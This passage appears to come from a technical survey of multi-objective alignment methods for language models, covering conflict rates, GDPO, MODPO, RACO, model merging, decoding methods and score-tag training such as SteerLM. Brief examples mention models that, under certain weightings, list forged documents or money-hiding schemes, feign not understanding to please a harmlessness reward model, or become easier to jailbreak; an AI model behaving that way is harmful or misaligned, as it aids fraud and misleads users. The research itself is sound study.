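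They describe HelpSteer as unaffected by the new decoding, which is true on average, but the comparison with the reference model changed for two of its pairs. Under greedy decoding, training for more verbosity improved both objectives at only one of six weightings. With repetition restricted, both means are above the reference at all six, and the same is true for complexity at all five of its weightings. These two pairs had correlations near zero and conflict rates just above 0.2. On the corrected scores, the conflict rate looks like a better guide than the correlation, because the one pair with a high conflict rate showed a trade-off and six of the seven settings with low rates improved on both objectives.

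Two objectives can be positively correlated and still conflict on every prompt, because the correlation is measured across prompts, while the conflict rate compares two responses to the *same* prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has two possible responses, scoring (4, 3) and (3, 4) on the two objectives, and a hard prompt has two that score (2, 1) and (1, 2). The objectives conflict on both prompts. But whichever responses the model gives, the easy prompt scores higher on both objectives, so the correlation is positive. A high correlation may therefore show only that some prompts are easier than others.

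The evidence is still thin. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, starting from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the outcome also depended on which training examples they kept. When they dropped examples longer than 512 tokens, they lost about two thirds of the HelpSteer pairs, and the correctness models no longer improved on both objectives at every weighting. They also tried training the second objective's reward model only on conflicting pairs. For instruction-following, this moved the results towards a trade-off, but the responses at the lower helpfulness weights were also less than half as long, so length confounds that result too.

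None of the study's seven pairs of objectives has a conflict rate between 0.23 and 0.77, so the results can't be used to set a threshold. The pairs also don't include helpfulness and harmlessness, although the same authors use that pair in a separate test of reusing trained models, where more weight on helpfulness did produce more harmful responses. An overall conflict rate could mislead for objectives like these. If 5% of the prompts in a dataset are dangerous requests, and the objectives conflict on all of those prompts and no others, the overall rate is about 0.05, which is lower than the rate for coherence. A developer would do better to compute the conflict rate separately for each kind of prompt.

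## Setting the trade-off during training, with no tag

Once every objective has a score, the most direct way to set a balance is fixed-weight training. Developers choose the preference weights, say 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and run the usual RLHF loop with the weighted sum of the scores as the reward. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward models or reward heads score each response on every objective, and the learning algorithm makes responses with high weighted sums more likely.

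A developer who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead has to train again, because the new weights change the reward for every response from the first step, and those rewards shape the model that generates later responses. Each trade-off therefore needs a separately trained model, although the same reward models can be reused.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the learning algorithm. It compares each response with the others written for the same prompt. If R is a response's weighted sum, its *advantage* is

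A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

and training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages. The division comes only after the objectives have been added together, so the objective with the widest spread of scores can still dominate, as *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, points out.

The remedy is to standardize each objective's scores within the group before weighting and adding them. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. The table applies both procedures to four responses with equal weights, using the sample standard deviation.

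| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Weighted sum | Helpful, standardized | Harmless, standardized | Weighted sum of standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.16 | 0.87 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.39 | −0.87 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.87 | **0.63** |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | **4.0** | 1.16 | −0.87 | 0.15 |

The fourth response has the highest sum of raw scores, even though it fails on harmlessness. Standardizing the scores puts the third response first, and it stays first as long as helpfulness has less than about 69% of the weight. With raw scores, the third response would come first only if helpfulness had less than a third of the weight.

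Like any rescaling, this can also amplify noise. If the harmlessness scores had been 0.51, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50, the last two columns would not change. The meaning of a weight also changes slightly. It now sets the importance of one standard deviation among the responses to this prompt, which can be a large difference on one prompt and a trivial one on another.

Liu and colleagues give a different argument for GDPO, which is that GRPO loses information. When two responses each pass or fail on two objectives, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 whether it is ahead on one objective or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead. GDPO gives it 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. They also claim an improvement for three responses whose totals are all 1, with passes of 1, 1, 0 on one objective and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights,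 however, GDPO gives no improvement in that example, because the two sets of standardized scores are exact opposites and cancel. A final step standardizes the combined advantages over the whole batch, which stops them from growing with the number of objectives. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

Leaving out the division in GRPO would also preserve the size of the lead. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where a 1.5-billion-parameter model learns to call software tools in a required format. The model learned to make better calls, but 0% of its outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO, averaged over five runs.

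The mathematics experiment compared GDPO with GRPO on three models and five benchmarks. Training rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. GDPO kept more responses within the limit in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate than GRPO in ten and less accurate in four. The largest difference in accuracy was for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME, a set of competition problems, where it scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, but 91.5% of its responses had been over the limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO.

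Neither method made the weights a dependable control. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, training a 7-billion-parameter model each time. The share of over-long responses on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when they lowered the weight to 0.25. Keeping a response short is much easier than getting the answer right, and the models reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps. The weight probably had little effect because once every response in a group is short enough, they all get the same length score, so the length advantage is zero whatever the weight.

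Giving the length reward only to correct answers helped. After that change, lowering the reward's weight steadily increased the share of over-long responses. At a weight of 1, the change raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and its share of over-long responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. So a developer can change the trade-off by redefining an objective, and sometimes has to because reweighting it has no effect.

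### A second objective as a margin inside DPO

Fixed-weight training doesn't require reinforcement learning. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), trains on comparisons for one objective and brings in the others through reward models. With two objectives, let w be the weight on helpfulness, y₁ the response that people found more helpful, y₂ the other response and r a reward model for harmlessness. The loss for the pair is

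−log σ( (1/w) · [ β log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)) − (1 − w) · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ] )

The derivation follows the one for DPO. For the best possible model, the weighted sum of the two rewards equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting (1 − w) times the harmlessness reward and dividing by w gives the helpfulness reward. The prompt term cancels as before, leaving the expression inside σ.

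At w = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. As w falls, the harmlessness margin matters more. Suppose the comparisons imply that y₁ is 1 point more helpful than y₂, and the reward model scores it 2 points lower on harmlessness. A model that fits the data exactly will have

β log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)) = w · 1 + (1 − w) · (−2)

With w = 0.8 the right-hand side is 0.4, so training favours the more helpful response. With w = 0.5 it is −0.5, and training shifts probability towards y₂ even though y₁ is labelled the better response in every example of this pair. The direction switches at w = 2/3. The weight cannot be zero because the equation divides by it. Tsoi and Dönmez used MODPO in their two-objective experiments, and for a weight of zero they loaded a model trained only on harmlessness. They reversed the sign of the margin when they wanted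 shorter responses instead of longer ones.

MODPO still needs a separate training run for each weighting w, but it needs only one harmlessness reward model for all of them. A competing paper, described below, nevertheless lists separate reward models for different weightings as a drawback of MODPO. In Zhou and colleagues' safety experiment, a run took about 4 GPU hours, compared with about 14 for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, and the trade-offs were at least as good. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to achieve with reinforcement learning because refusing to answer is enough. All their scores came from reward models or from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no human evaluation.

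### When the gradients conflict

The methods so far combine the objectives into a weighted sum and optimize that sum. Each objective's loss has a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters against the weighted sum of these gradients. When two gradients conflict, such a step can improve one objective and worsen the other, even if a different step would have improved both.

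Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for that other step. Their method, RACO, uses no reward models. It gives every objective its own DPO loss on its own comparisons, and at each training step it does the following:

1. Compute each loss's gradient, and from these the weighted gradient g₀.
2. Find the mixture of the gradients that best corrects g₀. The search uses conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), an earlier method that considers every direction within a distance c · |g₀| of g₀ and takes the one that does most for whichever loss would improve least.
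3. Cap each objective's share of the mixture at its preference weight.
4. Rescale the capped mixture to the length c · |g₀|, add it to g₀ and move the parameters against the result.

Step 3 is the new part, and an example with two parameters shows why it matters. The first loss has 80% of the weight and gradient (1, 0), and the second has 20% of the weight and gradient (−1, 1), so the weighted gradient is (0.6, 0.2). With c = 0.8, the best correcting mixture is 22% of the first gradient and 78% of the second. The cap reduces the second gradient's share from 78% to 20%. The table shows how fast each loss falls per unit of step size.

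| Direction | First loss (80%) | Second loss (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient alone | 0.60 | −0.40 (it rises) |
| With the uncapped correction | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| With the capped correction | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The uncapped correction resolves the conflict, but both losses then fall equally fast despite the 80/20 instruction. With the cap, both still fall, and most of the progress is on the objective the developer cares about more. Part of the gain comes from taking a step about 50% longer than the plain one. The cap has no effect if the best mixture consists entirely of the less important gradient, because rescaling after capping restores the original correction.

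Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, so no small step from it improves every objective. This guarantees that the method keeps to the chosen weights, but not that it reaches trade-offs plain weighted training could not, so the case for RACO depends on its results in practice.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. One task set summary quality, as judged by people, against brevity. In 60% of its roughly 93,000 pairs, the better summary was the longer one. They compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method without reward models. At unequal weights, the two alternatives generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. This comparison measured how strongly a model preferred the right summary in held-out pairs,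 rather than scoring summaries it wrote itself. A second task, which set quality against faithfulness, scored generated summaries, and RACO again had the best Pareto front.

RACO's results were less clear on helpfulness and harmlessness. With most of the weight on harmlessness, its models were much more helpful than the alternatives but slightly less harmless. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge told to put harmlessness first, preferred RACO's responses less than half the time in several comparisons, and an operator who had put 80% of the weight on harmlessness might well agree.

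*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) describes gradient methods such as CAGrad as computationally infeasible for large language models, though Chen and colleagues have since run a version of CAGrad on a model with 8 billion parameters. The paper's alternative, PAMA, avoids operations on gradients with billions of entries by computing the weights from the objectives' advantages, which are single numbers. It replaces negative advantages with zero, then puts all the weight on the objective with the smallest advantage. PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, with pairs of objectives such as harmlessness and long responses.

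*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles conflict between objectives by introducing them one at a time. Training starts with one of 15 objectives and adds the next when scores on the current ones stop fluctuating or a time limit runs out. Within each stage, the algorithm gives more weight to objectives with low scores. The average score across 16 benchmark measures was about 5 points higher than for the best alternative. Neither PAMA nor STAGE is much use for setting a chosen balance, because the algorithm, not the operator, sets the weights.

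### Reusing trained specialists

RACO and MODPO improve each specialist or reduce the compute needed to train it, but they don't reduce the number of specialists. Several other methods combine a few trained models to reach balances that none of them was trained for.

Rewarded Soups averages the specialists' parameters. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, note that the specialists must have the same architecture and the same starting point. The starting point matters because averaging two networks that behave identically can produce one that behaves differently. For example, suppose a network's output is u · v · x, where u and v are its parameters. The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) both multiply the input by 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies it by 6.25. This mismatch is less likely when the specialists begin from the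 same model and don't move far from it, but the method still relies on its not happening. Shi and colleagues also show that the best model for a weighted sum of objectives need not lie anywhere between the specialists' parameters.

Bone Soups still averages models but trains each one on a mixture of rewards, so the models being averaged are closer together. The mixing proportions then differ from the preference weights. If one model trained on 80% helpfulness and the other on 20%, a target of 65% requires three parts of the first to one part of the second, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A target of 90% is outside the range of the two models and would require a negative proportion.

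Multi-objective decoding, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, raises every specialist's probability for each candidate token to the power of that specialist's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. This is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the log-probabilities. The reason for multiplying comes from the formula behind DPO, in which an ideal specialist for reward rᵢ gives each response the probability π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β)/Zᵢ. With weights that add up to one,

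π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ ∝ π₀ · exp( (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β )

which is the ideal model for the weighted sum, and which therefore has the same trouble with dents in the Pareto front.

Multiplication can also produce a compromise that neither specialist ranks first. Suppose the helpful specialist gives "First" a probability of 0.60, "Please" 0.30 and "Sorry" 0.05, and the harmless specialist gives them 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60. With equal weights, "Please" scores highest at 0.30, while "First" and "Sorry" each score 0.17. Averaging the probabilities would instead put "First" and "Sorry" ahead, at 0.33 each.

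The equation holds for whole responses from ideal specialists that share a starting model and a value of β. Choosing one token at a time is an approximation, and real specialists fall short of the ideal. Even so, when Shi and colleagues balanced three objectives equally, their method gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging. Unlike averaging, it can also combine models of different sizes. It did worse than direct training at balancing harmlessness and humour, and slightly worse than MODPO on a safety task.

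Controlled decoding uses one language model, with no specialists, and trains a value model for each objective to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. At each step, the method multiplies the probability of each candidate token by exp((w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)/β), where V₁ and V₂ are the value models' predictions if that token comes next. The hard part is predicting the reward when the response is only a few words long.

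| Method | Main assumption | Models in memory during use | Forward passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | Somebody trained the weighting that the user wants | One | One |
| Rewarded Soups | Averaging the parameters of single-objective specialists gives a matching balance of behaviour | One, after merging | One |
| Bone Soups | The same, between models trained on reward mixtures | One, after merging | One |
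| Multi-objective decoding | Each specialist is close to ideal for its reward, and choosing token by token loses little | All specialists | One per specialist |
| Controlled decoding | Value models can predict the final reward from a partial response | One language model and the value models | One, plus scoring the candidate tokens |

The merging methods also have to store the original specialists to make new mixes later. Adapters reduce storage for every method that uses specialists, because the specialists can share one frozen base model.

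### How close reuse comes to direct training

Tsoi and Dönmez measured what is lost by reusing trained models when the objectives conflict. They trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 9,000 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained six versions with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then trained five more directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to test how well the first six could stand in for them.

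Nearest-model selection uses the trained model whose weight is closest to the target. Every target was halfway between two trained weights, and ties went to the lower one. Merging averaged the adapters of the two neighbouring models in equal parts. Each table cell gives the mean helpfulness score (higher is better), then the mean harm score (lower is better).

| Helpfulness weight | Trained directly | Nearest of the six | Two neighbours merged |
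|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −2.24 / −2.37 | −0.90 / −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 0.99 / 2.10 | 1.41 / 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 2.42 / 5.82 | 3.51 / 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 4.47 / 9.86 | 5.09 / 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 5.80 / 11.76 | 6.81 / 12.42 |

Selecting from six models gave scores that differed from the directly trained model's by an average of 1.06 on helpfulness and 2.32 on harm. Merging gave differences of 1.11 and 1.18, and selecting from only three models, at 0, 0.5 and 1, gave 2.01 and 2.79. These averages leave out the target of 0.5, where the set of three already contains the right model. With 0.5 included, merging is closer than selecting from six on both scores, at 0.90 and 0.97 against 1.06 and 2.28. Helpfulness rose by 10.7 points between the models at the two extremes and harm by 15.6, so the average difference after merging, with 0.5 included,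 was less than a tenth of the range on each score.

Some of selection's error comes from how it breaks ties. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, it chose the model trained with no weight on helpfulness, which missed by 2.02 and 4.90. The model at 0.2 was equally near and would have missed by 1.21 and 0.43. For merging, Tsoi and Dönmez averaged the adapters' matrices one by one. An adapter's effect is the product of two matrices, so, as in the tiny network above, averaging the matrices separately doesn't generally average the effects. In practice, every merged model scored between its two neighbours, so merging couldn't reproduce a directly trained model whose scores lay outside that interval.

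Tsoi and Dönmez count any difference from direct training as a gap, even when the merged model does better, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that merging did worse. At a weight of 0.3, the merged model was both more helpful and less harmful than the model trained for that weight. The model picked by nearest-model selection also did better on both measures at 0.7 and 0.9. Among the eleven trained models, the helpfulness score fell from 4.47 to 3.54 when the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.6 to 0.7, and from 5.80 to 4.75 when it rose from 0.8 to 0.9.

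Those two reversals look like training noise. Each model was trained only once, and two runs at the same weight might well differ by as much as the merged models differed from the trained ones. Until somebody repeats the runs, a developer who needs one exact balance should train at that weight and also score the models at neighbouring weights, since one of them may be better on both objectives.

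## Teaching a model to obey requested scores

A specialist, or a mixture of specialists, stores the balance between objectives in its parameters. Score tags set that balance in the prompt instead, but the model first has to learn what the tags mean. Developers usually teach it by fine-tuning on responses whose scores they already know. This takes little compute, but it doesn't guarantee that the data contain anything like the combination of scores a user will request, or that the model's own responses will match the tag.

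All the experiments below date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now several generations old. The reported scores are therefore not evidence of how well a current model would follow a tag. The procedures still carry over to newer models, and so do problems caused by the data or the loss.

### SteerLM: score the data, then train on the scores

NVIDIA researchers introduced SteerLM in 2023. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, describe its four steps:

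1. Train an attribute predictor, a model that scores any response on several qualities.
2. Run the predictor on every response in a fine-tuning dataset and write the scores into the prompts.
3. Fine-tune a language model on these labelled prompts and their responses.
4. Sample varied, high-quality responses from the new model and train on those as well.

Wang and colleagues built the attribute predictor, a reward model, by adding nine reward heads to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Five heads predicted the HelpSteer attributes, using the original dataset of 37,120 rated responses. The other four predicted quality, creativity, humour and toxicity, as rated in Open Assistant, a set of conversations by volunteers.

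A labelled training example might look like this (the layout is illustrative, and it shows only the five HelpSteer scores):

> What is gravity? *helpfulness: 3, correctness: 4, coherence: 4, complexity: 1, verbosity: 0* Gravity is the pull that objects with mass exert on each other.

The part in italics is the score tag. The model learns from such examples that low complexity and verbosity scores go with a short, plain answer. A three-paragraph response about curved spacetime would have a different tag, perhaps with 4 for complexity and 3 for verbosity. After training, the operator requests scores by writing the tag, and the model then generates the response.

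Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the Open Assistant conversations alone, so the HelpSteer data influenced it only through the scores in the tags. They then requested scores of 0 for creativity, humour and toxicity and 4 for everything else. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with GPT-4 as the judge, the model averaged 7.54 out of 10, compared with 6.29 for the same model fine-tuned on the same conversations without tags. Leaving any one of the five HelpSteer scores out of the tags lowered the average to between 6.92 and 7.17. Since the responses were the same in all these runs, the gain must come from the labels.

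A high average at one setting doesn't show that the tags control the output, and Wang and colleagues tested that only briefly. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity moved the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades, which most readers probably wouldn't notice. They also dropped the fourth step, sampling and retraining, because it had added little in early trials.

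### Rewards-in-Context: going after the scores that the data lack

In Rewards-in-Context, sampling and retraining have a more specific purpose. The first stage is close to SteerLM's: Yang and colleagues fine-tune on prompts tagged with normalized reward scores, in the format shown earlier. If a response scores 2.1 for helpfulness in a dataset with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the number in its tag is (2.1 − 0.5)/1.2, or 1.3. The loss for one response is

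−Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, r₁, …, r_N, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, r₁ to r_N are the scores in the tag and yᵢ is the response's i-th token. This is the ordinary supervised loss with the scores added to what the model reads. A further objective costs one more reward model and a few more tokens per prompt.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in this way on a public dataset of about 160,000 prompts with responses. Most of those responses score near the average on both objectives, and very few lie near the Pareto front, where users will want the model to operate. The online stage generates the missing examples:

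1. Pick prompts at random and request the maximum score on every objective except one, which gets a random value from its range.
2. Have the model write a response to each request.
3. Score the responses with the reward models and discard the poor ones.
4. Put the scores that the responses really achieved into their tags, and fine-tune on them along with a selection of the original data.

If the request is (4.0, 1.3) but the response scores (1.7, 0.9), the response's training tag is (1.7, 0.9). A request that is too high therefore doesn't put a false label into the data.

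The filter in step 3, multi-objective rejection sampling, discards a response only if it scores at or below a threshold on *every* objective. The default threshold is the 0.7 quantile, the score that 70% of responses don't exceed. A response in the top 30% for harmlessness therefore stays however low its helpfulness score, because it may lie on the front. With two independent scores, the filter discards 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of responses. It discards 70% if the scores always rise together and 40% if one always falls as the other rises.

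The first stage took 54 GPU hours, and each online round of 20,000 new responses took about 50 more. Online training improved the Pareto front. The filter helped only slightly, and mixing in the original data made no significant difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on the model's own attempts at ambitious requests.

In one published example, a user wants to get a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists the forged documents to obtain. With equal weights, it gives ordinary advice on job applications. With all the weight on harmlessness, it pretends not to understand the question, which presumably scores well with the harmlessness reward model.

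### From preference weights to requested scores

Rewards-in-Context has to turn users' preference weights into requested scores, and the best pair of scores for "80% helpful, 20% harmless" depends on which scores the model can reach. If helpfulness can rise to 2.9 before harmlessness suffers, requesting 2.0 gives up helpfulness without making the model more harmless. Any rule for turning weights into scores therefore relies on a guess about the shape of the Pareto front.

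The linear rule, described earlier, treats each weight as a fraction of the score's range. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a range of −2 to 3 on both objectives, the requested scores are −2 + 0.8 × 5 = 2.0 and −2 + 0.2 × 5 = −1.0. The two requests add up to 1.0 whatever the weights are, so the rule in effect treats the front as a straight line from (3, −2) to (−2, 3). If the real front bulges outwards, both requested scores are too low, as in the earlier example where response B beat the request.

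Yang and colleagues derive better rules from a small optimization problem. Let z₁ and z₂ be the positions of the two requests within their ranges, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The problem is to maximize

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, subject to z₁^p + z₂^p ≤ 1

where p sets the assumed shape of the front. With p = 2 the front is a quarter circle, and the solution divides each weight by √(w₁² + w₂²). For weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the divisor is √0.68, or about 0.825, which gives positions of 0.970 and 0.243 and requests of 2.85 and −0.79. The tag would contain 2.9 and −0.8.

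As p grows, the quarter circle approaches a square, in which both objectives can reach their maximum together. The exact solution for p = ∞ is (3, 3) at every weighting, so changing the weights has no effect. Yang and colleagues replace it with a practical rule. With N objectives, any objective whose weight is at least 1/N gets its maximum, and any other gets a position of N times its weight. Here the weight of 0.2 becomes a position of 0.4, so the requested score is −2 + 0.4 × 5 = 0.0.

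| Weights | Linear rule | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | (2.0, −1.0) | (2.85, −0.79) | (3.0, 0.0) |
| 0.6, 0.4 | (1.0, 0.0) | (2.16, 0.77) | (3.0, 2.0) |
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.54, 1.54) | (3.0, 3.0) |

In their tests, the rules for p = 2 and p = ∞ performed almost identically, and both beat the linear rule. They chose p = ∞ for simplicity. Its success is a little surprising because, with equal weights, it sets both requested scores to the maximum even though the objectives conflict and probably no response achieves both. The results suggest that requesting an impossible pair of scores still raises both, whereas requesting middling scores produces a middling response.

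The derivation also assumes that each achieved score rises linearly with its own requested score and doesn't depend on the other request. A developer can check this by requesting a grid of score pairs and measuring the achieved scores. The developer can then look up the best request for each weighting in those measurements instead of calculating it.

### Training on whether the output matches the tag

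Supervised fine-tuning doesn't test whether a model's own responses match the requested scores. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to an existing response, given a tag that describes it. Much of a response is predictable from the question alone, so a model can reach a fairly low loss while making little use of the tag. The online stage of Rewards-in-Context scores the model's own responses but then relabels them with the scores they received, so the model isn't penalized for missing the requested scores.

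Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, add a penalty by means of DPO. They first fine-tune Mistral-7B on 114,000 examples, including prompts with one, two or three tags such as "helpfulness: 5". In the second stage the tag also determines which response in a pair counts as the better one. Each response gets the value

R = ω₁g₁ + ω₂g₂ + … + ω_m g_m

If the tag specifies a score cᵢ for objective i, then gᵢ = −λᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ|, where pᵢ is the response's rating on that objective. If the tag gives no score for the objective, gᵢ = pᵢ. The weights ωᵢ balance the objectives, and λᵢ sets the penalty for missing a requested score.

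For example, response A might be rated 5 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty, and response B 2 and 3. We assume that λ is 0.5 and that the ω weights are equal, so they don't affect the ranking. Under the tag "helpfulness: 5", A gets 0 + 4 = 4 and B gets −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, so DPO trains the model towards A. Under "helpfulness: 2", A gets −1.5 + 4 = 2.5 and B gets 0 + 3 = 3, so the ranking reverses and DPO trains the model towards B.

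The next table shows the mean scores out of 10 that GPT-4 gave as the requested level rises from 1 to 5. Harmlessness has only a low and a high setting.

| Objective | Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Tagged fine-tuning only | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| Helpfulness | Then plain DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| Helpfulness | Then tag-dependent DPO | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |
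| Honesty | Tagged fine-tuning only | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.96 | 8.26 | 8.54 |
| Honesty | Then plain DPO | 8.30 | 8.07 | 8.50 | 8.56 | 8.78 |
| Honesty | Then tag-dependent DPO | 5.36 | 6.86 | 6.32 | 8.34 | 8.80 |
| Harmlessness | Tagged fine-tuning only | 5.1 | – | – | – | 6.3 |
| Harmlessness | Then plain DPO | 7.5 | – | – | – | 7.2 |
| Harmlessness | Then tag-dependent DPO | 1.56 | – | – | – | 7.64 |

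Plain DPO almost erased the control that fine-tuning had taught, which makes sense if it rewards the better response regardless of the tag. Tag-dependent DPO restored that control and greatly widened the range of scores, but nearly all the extra range is at the low end. At level 5 it beats plain DPO by 0.09 on helpfulness and 0.02 on honesty. Few users want a deliberately bad answer, so the useful part of the range is much narrower than the full range in the table. The steps are also uneven. Honesty falls when the requested level rises from 2 to 3, and helpfulness hardly changes between levels 4 and 5.

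The low harmlessness setting is a hazard. With it, the model scored 1.56 on a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, while a model fine-tuned without tags scored 2.60. Guo et al. and Yang et al. both warn that malicious users could exploit such settings, so an operator would want to control who can write the tag.

Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 over the three objectives, compared with 6.38 for plain DPO. But the 7.69 combines the helpfulness score under the helpfulness tag, the honesty score under the honesty tag and the harmlessness score under the harmlessness tag. When the same tag is used for every prompt, the average over the three objectives is 6.26 with the helpfulness tag, 6.71 with the honesty tag and 5.92 with the harmlessness tag. A variant of DPO that trains on the objectives one after another also reached 6.71, without tags. The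 method's advantage therefore depends on a person or another system picking the right tag for each prompt.

Using several tags at once might avoid that problem, as one example suggests. When asked how to hide money from the police, with tags requesting 5 for helpfulness and honesty, the model lists offshore accounts and shell companies. When the tags also request 5 for harmlessness, it warns that hiding the money is illegal and suggests lawful ways to protect wealth.

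SteerLM 2.0, from the HelpSteer2 paper, tackles the same weakness by defining what a perfectly obedient model would do. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

Here a is the set of requested scores, P(y | x) is the probability that an untagged model gives response y to prompt x, and P(a | x, y) is the probability that this response has the requested scores. The ideal model reweights the untagged model's responses by how likely each one is to have those scores. Reward heads output single numbers rather than probabilities, so Wang and colleagues use a Beta distribution to spread each prediction over the possible levels.

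To train towards this target, they have the original SteerLM model, Q′, write ten responses to each prompt. Each response gets two numbers:

w = P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x)  and  b = Q(y | a, x) / Q′(y | a, x)

where Q is the model in training. They rescale the ten values of w to add up to one, and do the same for b. Training then raises the probability of a response if its w is larger than its b and lowers it if w is smaller. Suppose there are just three responses, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of having the requested scores, and P(y | x)/Q′(y | a, x) is the same for all three. The w values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Since Q starts as a copy of Q′, every b is initially one third. The first response becomes more likely, the second slightly less likely and the third much less likely. Supervised fine-tuning has no such way to push down a response that misses its tag.

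Wang and colleagues trained on a single combination of requested scores, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity, though they acknowledge that, in theory, training should sample many combinations. Over two rounds, the MT-Bench score rose from 8.17 to 8.28. They report benchmark results but not how closely the responses matched the requested scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether control improved.

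### Requests that the data don't support

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond to tags like those in its training data. HelpSteer rates five qualities on five levels each, which allows 3,125 combinations, and its 37,120 responses are spread very unevenly over them. Helpfulness and correctness are closely correlated in the dataset, so a model asked for 4 on helpfulness and 0 on correctness has probably seen few such examples, if any.

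Yang and colleagues encountered this problem with rewards that rise together. They tried two reward models trained on very similar data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and then length and reading level, which had a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair produced a clear front. They suggest that the model had learned the correlation and followed one reward while ignoring the other. When all the weight is on one objective, their rule sets the requested scores to the top of one reward's range and the bottom of the other's, and correlated data contain very few responses with such scores. This hardly matters for the two similar reward models, because there is little to trade off, but somebody might well want a long text in simple language.

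Requests can also go beyond the range of the data. To stop a few extreme scores from stretching the scale, Yang and colleagues set its ends at the highest and lowest of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution, usually around 4 and −4. If the scores were normal and independent, about one response in 30,000 would reach 4 on a given objective, and about one in a billion would reach it on both. The request for equal weights under the p = ∞ rule is therefore an extrapolation. In a test with a single reward, higher requests brought higher scores, and Yang and colleagues see potential for going past the observed range. The online stage also helps by adding examples closer to the front.

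The best scores to request can change when the scoring data change. In the 2023 experiments, Wang and colleagues got good results by requesting 4 for complexity and verbosity. With reward heads trained on HelpSteer2, they found that 2 worked better, because the responses in the newer data were more complex and about three times as long. A complexity rating of 4 is also rare in HelpSteer2, at 3.3 standard deviations above the mean.

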